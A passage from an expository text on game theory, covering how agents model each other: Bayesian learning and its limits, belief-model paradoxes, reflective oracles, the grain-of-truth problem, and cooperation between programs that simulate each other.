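An agent can use Bayes' rule to compare the models on its list, but not to test whether any of them is right. Suppose Alice always plays paper in the opening example. Both of Bob's models give paper a probability of 0.1, so his odds between them never change. If he starts with equal odds, he plays rock and loses every round, while still expecting to gain 0.35 a round.

Bob can notice the problem by checking whether the moves were unlikely under all his models. Ten papers in a row would have a probability of one in ten billion under either of them. He can also add a flexible model that predicts Alice's next move only from counts of her past moves. Suppose he gives it an initial probability of 0.01 and starts the counts with one imaginary play each of rock, paper and scissors. After three papers, its probability has risen to about 0.5, and Bob switches to scissors. Bayes'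 rule can't raise a probability from zero, so a model he leaves out can never gain probability. Theoretical guarantees of learning therefore usually require the truth to have a positive probability from the start.

Other failures are harder to notice because the predictions are good. In Gal and Pfeffer's game, an Alice who follows the pattern and one who reasons three steps further both play rock, so watching more rounds won't distinguish them. Confusing them does no harm as long as both keep playing the same way, but the second Alice may change her move when she realises that Bob isn't doing what she expected. Xie and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in hide-and-seek. A seeker who thinks the hider will choose the left with probability 0.51 makes the same choice as one who thinks the probability is 0.99, so a good score is weak evidence of an accurate model. Even two opponents with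 the same current probabilities may update them differently after the next move.

An agent can sometimes act in a way that helps it tell which of its models of another agent is right. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) describes probing actions, which reveal more about the other agents without leaving the planner worse off later. In one example, an agent moving through a crowded grid can take a shortest path and, on the same move, see another agent take an action that reveals its destination. In another, a planner that accounted for how its beliefs would change reached its goal in five steps, while simpler planners took six or seven.

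An opponent who changes can also exploit what Bob has learned. Suppose he starts from equal odds and Alice plays rock twenty times. He plays paper from the second round on and wins nineteen times. But the odds in favour of the pattern are now 8²⁰ to 1, so if she switches to scissors, he keeps playing paper and loses the next twenty rounds. If he had allowed a 2% chance in every round that Alice had switched from one model to the other, his probability for the pattern would have levelled off at about 0.98, and he would have lost only two rounds before changing to rock. But he could then never become completely sure which model fits Alice, even if she never switched.

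Language models have also had trouble with such changes. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) switched the opponent's strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to exploit the other's cooperation. The language models detected the switch, but changed their own strategy about 24.5 rounds later than people did.

Assuming a fixed chance that Alice will switch helps if her changes don't depend on Bob. If she is responding to him, every change he makes also changes what he is trying to learn. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner, even in repeated games where both players want to coordinate. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest arranging the agents in levels so that each adapts only to those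 below, which requires the partner to be at a lower level.

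## Where self-reference defeats the model, and some repairs

A modeller who wants to treat the agents alike can't arrange them in levels, since each agent's beliefs then refer to the other's. The loops of types in earlier sections were circular in this way without causing trouble, but some statements about beliefs contradict themselves when they are circular, and some calculations never finish.

### A belief that Ann can't hold

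*An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (Brandenburger and Keisler, 2006) presents a combination of beliefs that can't exist: "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

An assumption here is a person's strongest belief, the one that implies all their others. Suppose Bob has ruled out all but three of Ann's possible states of mind. He assumes that she is in one of those three. He also believes weaker statements, such as that she is in one of four states that include those three, but he doesn't assume them.

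The contradiction appears when we ask whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

1. Suppose she does. She thinks this is exactly what Bob assumes about her, so in her view he is right. She therefore doesn't believe that his assumption is wrong.
2. Suppose she doesn't. She thinks Bob assumes that she does, so in her view he is wrong. She therefore does believe that his assumption is wrong.

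Brandenburger and Keisler describe this as a two-person version of Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. That set would contain itself if and only if it didn't.

They also give a proof that doesn't use the word "wrong". Their belief model has a set of states for Ann and a set for Bob. For each state, it lists which of the other person's states the person in that state considers possible. Each list contains at least one state, and the model has no probabilities. A state of Ann's is *diagonal* if, in every state of Bob's that she considers possible from it, Bob rules it out. Suppose that Ann is in state *x* and is sure that Bob assumes she is in a diagonal state. Then, in every state of Bob's that she considers possible, Bob considers all the diagonal states possible and no others.

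1. If *x* is diagonal, every Bob whom Ann considers possible considers *x* possible too. But then *x* isn't diagonal.
2. If *x* isn't diagonal, some Bob whom Ann considers possible also considers *x* possible. But he considers only diagonal states possible, so *x* is diagonal.

The first step works only because Bob assumes that Ann's state is diagonal. If he merely believed it, he would still consider only diagonal states possible, but he could have ruled some of them out, including *x*.

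The contradiction remains even if Ann is unaware of some of her own beliefs. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, compares it with G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining but I don't believe it", which someone could consistently believe if they lacked this awareness. Ann still can't believe that Bob has the assumption in the paradox, because the argument only requires her beliefs to be consistent.

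### Every model has a hole

A statement about one person is a hole in a belief model if it is true in some of that person's states but the other person does not assume it in any of theirs. A model is complete for a language if no statement in that language is a hole. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language, which uses "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some" to combine statements about who considers what possible.

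In a finite model, counting alone shows that some set of states is a hole. If Bob has two states, they form three non-empty sets, so Ann needs three states to assume each of them. Her three states form seven non-empty sets, so Bob needs seven states, and Ann then needs 127. We can always add enough states for one person, but this gives the other more sets to assume, so no finite model has enough states for both.

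Counting doesn't settle whether an infinite model can be complete, because a language may describe only some of the possible sets. For example, a complete model can exist if the language can't express who considers what possible. If it can, the theorem shows that there is a hole among a few simple statements. These include that Bob rules out nothing, that Ann believes this, that Bob believes she believes it, and that Ann believes Bob's assumption is wrong.

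The result matters most to theorists who want to derive a solution concept from the players' reasoning. Brandenburger and Keisler cite two such derivations that need a complete model. Both can justify solving a game backward from its last move. Under the theorem, these derivations must restrict the players' language, because if players could use all the analyst's tools, there would be statements they could think about but not assume.

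A modeller who only wants to represent two particular managers can usually ignore the problem, because a small type space doesn't have to include every belief someone could describe.

### Restricting what agents can assume

The simplest repair is to require only that each agent be able to believe every possible statement. Suppose Ann and Bob have equally large infinite sets of states, matched one-to-one, and in each of her states Ann is certain of Bob's matching state. Bob's beliefs work the same way. If a statement is true in at least one of Bob's states, Ann believes it in her matching state. Brandenburger and Keisler use this construction to show that the paradox depends on assumption rather than on belief alone.

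Another repair keeps assumption but removes "not" from the language. The players can still use "and", "or", "all", "some", "believes" and "assumes", and Brandenburger and Keisler prove that a complete model then exists. The players can say that Ann considers it possible that Bob hasn't ruled out her actual state, but they can't negate this to say that her state is diagonal.

*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) explains why negation causes the trouble. Let *q* be the statement that Ann considers possible a Bob who hasn't ruled out her actual state, and let *O* be any operation that turns one statement into another. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes *O*(*q*). As in the two-step proof, it follows that *q* is true of her exactly when *O*(*q*) is. This is impossible if *O* is "not". Operations built without negation preserve implication (if one statement implies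 another, the same holds after *O* is applied to both), and a standard theorem guarantees that any such operation leaves some statement unchanged.

Abramsky and Zvesper also extend the argument to longer chains, in which Ann believes that Carol believes that Bob assumes something. So adding people between Ann and Bob doesn't avoid the paradox.

The complete model for the language without "not" comes from a topological construction, which depends on which states are close to one another. Each type is an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and two types are close if their sequences begin with the same long run of digits. A set is closed if it contains every state that its members approach. In this model, for each non-empty closed set, there is a type that can assume it. The diagonal states don't form a closed set, so they can be a hole without making the model incomplete in this weaker sense.

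Brandenburger and Keisler note that earlier constructions of models with all possible beliefs, such as the universal type space, also rely on topological or measure-theoretic conditions. Such conditions can matter for solution concepts too. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* shows that, in games with infinitely many actions and no continuity, whether every rationalizable action is consistent with common belief in rationality depends on the axioms of set theory.

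These repairs leave open Brandenburger and Keisler's question of whether there is a language weak enough to have a complete model for every game but strong enough to express rationality and support the usual solution concepts.

### Why knowledge has no universal space

The universal type space describes beliefs as probabilities. Economists also use knowledge spaces, which divide the possible situations into groups that a player can't tell apart, with a separate division for each player. A player knows whatever is true in every situation in the group he is in. A knowledge space would be universal if a modeller could map every other knowledge space into it without changing the facts or what anyone knows. *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* (Heifetz and Samet, 1998) proves that no universal knowledge space exists if there are at least two players and two possible facts.

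They trace the difference to continuity. If a series of events grows towards a limit, their probabilities grow towards the probability of the limit, but knowledge doesn't work this way. Suppose that Bob hasn't seen any of the messages in an exchange like the one in the email game. One version of him knows that the exchange has ended but considers every number of messages possible. Another version thinks that it may also go on forever. Neither knows that there were at most ten messages, at most a thousand, or at most any other number. These events grow towards the event that the exchange has ended, yet only the first version knows that it has.

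If the two Bobs assigned probabilities, their answers to these questions would differ. For the Bob who is certain that the exchange has ended, the probability of at most *n* messages approaches 1 as *n* grows. If the other Bob gives a 0.1 chance to an endless exchange, his probability approaches 0.9. A player's probabilities for statements of every finite order therefore determine his beliefs about the limit of those statements, but his knowledge of the statements may not determine what he knows about the limit.

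Heifetz and Samet turn this into a proof with a story about two drinkers and a coin toss. Each drinker has a record that lists him as sober or drunk at stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. If he is sober at stage 0, he knows how the coin landed. If he is sober at any later stage, he knows whether the other drinker was sober at the previous stage. Each knows his own record, and both are drunk from some stage onward.

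A drinker can't learn at any finite stage whether the other drinker's final run of drunkenness began at an even or an odd stage, because he is eventually drunk himself and can't rule out that the other stayed sober longer. He can learn it at an extra stage after all the finite ones, if he is sober then. This creates a new fact for the other to know or not know, and the sequence continues. Heifetz and Samet construct a space for every length of sequence, including infinite ones, and prove that a space can't map into one with a shorter sequence. For any space proposed as universal, there is therefore another that doesn't map into it.

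*Hierarchies of knowledge* (Heifetz and Samet, 1999) gives a partial repair. It constructs a standard space for each length of hierarchy and shows that any knowledge space without duplicate states fits into one that is long enough. A finite model needs only a finite length, for the same reason that the search for duplicate types always stops.

Even when beliefs are probabilities, whether a universal type space exists depends on how "type space" is defined. In *The non-existence of a universal topological type space*, Pintér (2009) finds that none exists among topological type spaces, although one does if a type space only has to specify which events have probabilities.

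### Programs that never finish

A modeller can avoid describing all possible beliefs by writing each agent as a program. Suppose Alice's program runs Bob's to see whether he will pitch out, and then chooses her best response. Bob's program does the same with hers. Alice's program then starts Bob's, which starts a copy of Alice's, and so on, so no copy ever reaches a decision.

If the agents meet repeatedly, they can learn from each other's moves instead. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually predict each other accurately if their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually choose. Beliefs that contain a "grain of truth" meet this condition, meaning that each player gives the other's actual strategy a positive probability, however small. If the players also choose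 best responses, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A small probability is enough because it limits how often a player can be badly wrong. Suppose Alice's strategy doesn't randomise and Bob initially gives it a probability of 0.001. The probability he gives to her actual sequence of moves can't fall below 0.001, however long they play. But that probability at least halves each time he gives the move Alice actually makes next a probability of one half or less. Ten halvings would take it below 0.001, so this can happen at most nine times.

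It is much harder to find beliefs that contain a grain of truth for both players. Alice has to consider Bob's actual strategy possible, but that strategy is his best response to his own beliefs about her. The same holds with the roles reversed.

Kalai and Lehrer give an example where this works, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player thinks the other will cooperate up to some round, perhaps forever, and then defect for good, or defect earlier if their opponent does. Neither knows which round the other has chosen, and the best response to that uncertainty is a strategy of the same kind. Each player's list of possible strategies therefore contains the one the other actually uses.

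Baseball is a less convenient example. Suppose the runner is slow, and each manager believes the other acts with a fixed but unknown probability. Each initially considers every probability equally likely and cares only about the current round. After *k* pitch-outs in *n* rounds, Alice expects another with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and Bob forecasts steals the same way. Alice steals if her forecast is below 0.2 and otherwise holds the runner. Bob pitches out if his forecast is above 0.2 and otherwise does not.

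| Rounds | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | holds | pitches out |
| 4–19 | holds | saves the pitch |
| 20–24 | steals | saves the pitch |
| 25–26 | steals | pitches out |

In round 20, Bob assigns a probability of 1/21, or about 0.05, to a steal, although Alice is certain to steal. Neither manager acts with a fixed probability, so neither's real strategy is on the list. An observer might not notice the problem, because rules of this kind bring the average frequencies towards the equilibrium in games like this one, while the players' forecasts for individual rounds stay wrong.

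A longer list doesn't necessarily help. Suppose Bob considers every program that is sure to produce a move in each round. If his own forecasting method were such a program, Alice could run it and always make the move he considered less likely. Her strategy would then be on his list, so by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem he would have to learn to predict her moves, but he couldn't, because she would always make the one he considered less likely. His method therefore can't be on the list, and neither, in general, can a strategy that depends on its forecasts.

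John Nachbar argued in a series of papers from 1997 onward that this difficulty is general. According to *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001), his work shows that it is hard in such games to find any plausible family of beliefs that contains the players' own best responses.

Their own result doesn't depend on the form of the beliefs, or even on the players being Bayesian. It concerns games in which the players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose each manager's payoffs differ slightly from the ones in the table, by private amounts drawn from a continuous range before the first round. For managers who care only about the current round, the argument goes as follows:

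1. Suppose both managers forecast accurately, and each strictly prefers one action. Each is then certain to take that action, and the other expects it. But no pair of certain actions consists of two best responses, so at least one of them must be randomising.
2. A manager randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. For Alice, this means that her forecast of a pitch-out must equal her private threshold, which might be 0.2137 instead of 0.2.
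3. Her forecast can depend only on her initial beliefs and the moves so far. After any number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so there are only finitely many forecasts she could have. Her threshold could be any number in a continuous range, so the probability of an exact match is zero.

Foster and Young credit James Jordan with the first argument of this kind, in 1993. They extend it to players who plan ahead, whatever learning rule those players use. In some games, however long play continues, at least one player's forecasts are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds.

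### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a different approach, based on a hypothetical oracle that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question specifies a program and a threshold *p*. The oracle answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 with a probability above *p* and "no" if the probability is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever chance of "yes" makes its answers consistent with the programs' behaviour.

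This freedom lets the oracle handle a program designed to contradict it. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 1 if the answer is "no" and 0 if the answer is "yes".

1. If its probability of outputting 1 were above one half, the oracle would say "yes". The program would then always output 0, so the probability would be zero.
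2. If the probability were below one half, the oracle would say "no". The program would then always output 1, so the probability would be one.
3. The probability must therefore be exactly one half. The oracle may answer at random in that case, and if it says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time.

An oracle that always gave the same answer to the same question would fail here. If the oracle can answer randomly, a fixed-point theorem of the kind used to prove that Nash equilibria exist shows that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently. When a program might never finish, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one output or the other, so it can still answer even if the simulation never ends.

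The baseball managers can use the same oracle. When the runner is slow, Alice's program queries the oracle on whether the probability that Bob's program will pitch out is above 0.2. Her program steals if the answer is "no" and does not steal if it is "yes". Bob's program also queries it, on whether the probability that Alice's program will steal is above 0.2, and pitches out if the answer is "yes".

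If Alice stole with probability above 0.2, Bob would always pitch out, so she would always hold. If she stole with probability below 0.2, Bob would always save the pitch, so she would always steal. Her probability must therefore be exactly 0.2, and the same reasoning gives 0.2 for Bob. To produce these rates, the oracle returns "yes" to Alice with probability 0.8 and to Bob with probability 0.2. Together the two programs play the mixed equilibrium, although neither contains an instruction to randomise.

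All the programs have to use the same oracle. If a game has several equilibria, different oracles can select different ones. Liz and Robert could meet in the department store if they shared an oracle that selected the second floor, but the theory doesn't explain how they would come to share it.

### A solution to the grain of truth problem

In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct a large set of strategies that contains a grain of truth. Their convergence result covers players who don't know the game. It uses Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the player try things that a Bayesian might never test, just as Ann never tested her forecast of Carol.

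In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned ordinary Bayesian players. The newer paper supplies the missing proof.

Their set contains the strategies a program can follow if it has access to random numbers and a reflective oracle. It includes every computable strategy. It also includes a best response to any reasonable mixture of its own members, because a program can use the oracle to find which action has the higher expected payoff. The earlier argument about Bob's forecasting method therefore no longer applies. If Alice tries to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, her strategy is still on Bob's list, and she ends up randomising.

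Wyeth and colleagues prove that in a known repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs about this set approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy. Players who use Thompson sampling approach one even if they don't know the game, as long as the game is computable.

This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, who draw their players' payoffs from a continuous range in which almost every number is uncomputable. The set that Wyeth and colleagues construct has only as many strategies as there are programs, so every strategy in it can have a positive probability, but the opponents in a continuous range can't all have one.

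The oracle is far from a practical algorithm. Wyeth and colleagues show that it is limit-computable, which means a program can produce estimates that converge to the right answers. But the program generally can't determine how close its current estimate is, so an agent that has to act by a deadline doesn't know how far to trust it. The players also have to weigh every possible program, which no real computer can do.

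### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same oracles to agents that predict their own actions as well as those of other agents. Such an agent can treat its own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that plays against a copy of itself may expect the copy to make the same choice with probability *m*, whichever choice that is. Its expected payoff is then 3*m* from cooperating and *m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m* from defecting, so cooperating is better if *m* is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

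This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects. It recommends defecting even against an exact copy, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential approach is the rational one for agents that are part of the world they predict, but the ordinary Nash equilibrium matches causal decision theory.

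They define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response given all its beliefs, including beliefs about how its own actions are linked to others'. They prove that their agents approach such an equilibrium, at least approximately, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Reflective oracles provide a set of hypotheses that meets this condition and includes every computable universe.

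The agents consider simpler universes more likely. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the agents start out expecting some similarity. The theory is idealised and faces the same computational obstacles as the work by Wyeth and colleagues. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical parallel in today's foundation models, which can also predict actions and observations together.

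### Simulation that stops at random

Programs that can run each other don't need an oracle if they sometimes choose a move without running the other program. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed such a program for the prisoner's dilemma. With probability 0.05, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's move against it and copies that move.

When two such programs meet, each simulation has a 0.05 chance of being the last. The chain contains 0.95/0.05 = 19 simulations on average, and it ends with probability 1. The last copy cooperates, so the copy that ran it also cooperates, and so on back to the real players, who therefore always cooperate.

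The program is also hard to exploit. With the payoffs above, a program that always defects against it gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, while one that always cooperates gets 3. If the other program cooperates with probability *c*, its expected payoff is 1.2 + 2.75*c* − 0.95*c*², which increases with *c* and reaches 3 at *c* = 1. So if two players both choose this program, neither has a reason to switch, and causal decision theory is enough to show this.

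A higher stopping probability shortens the chain but makes defection more tempting:

| Probability of stopping | Average simulations | Payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.20 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 1.80 |
| 0.33 | 2 | 2.33 |

If a program's chance of cooperating unconditionally is above one third, another program can do better against it by defecting occasionally. The first program's simulations of the second still show cooperation most of the time, and the unconditional cooperation more than makes up for the times they show defection.

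Alice's program cooperates with any program that reliably cooperates with it, even if the two aren't identical. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, by contrast, will defect if someone changes a comment in the other's code. Only one of the two programs needs to stop at random. If Bob's program always runs Alice's and copies the result, the chain still ends when one of Alice's copies stops, after 38 simulations on average.

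Random stopping guarantees an answer, but not an equilibrium. Suppose the baseball managers use it with a slow runner. Each manager's program has a 0.05 chance of stopping without simulating the other, in which case Alice holds and Bob saves the pitch. Otherwise, it runs the other's program and chooses the best response to the action it produces. Alice then steals with probability 0.50 and Bob pitches out with probability 0.47, although both rates are 0.2 in equilibrium. Stealing is worth about −1.8 to Alice and holding is worth 0.9, so she would do better to ignore the simulation and always hold. She can't learn from a single simulated action how likely Bob is to take it.

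Running the other program several times would give her a better estimate, but the copies would multiply. If every program runs two others unless it stops, each one starts 1.9 more on average, and the calculation finishes only about one time in nineteen. The same happens in a three-player game if each program runs both of the others. The programs can avoid this by reading from a shared list of random numbers, so that all the copies at a given depth stop together. The calculation then always ends, but the number of copies still doubles with each step.
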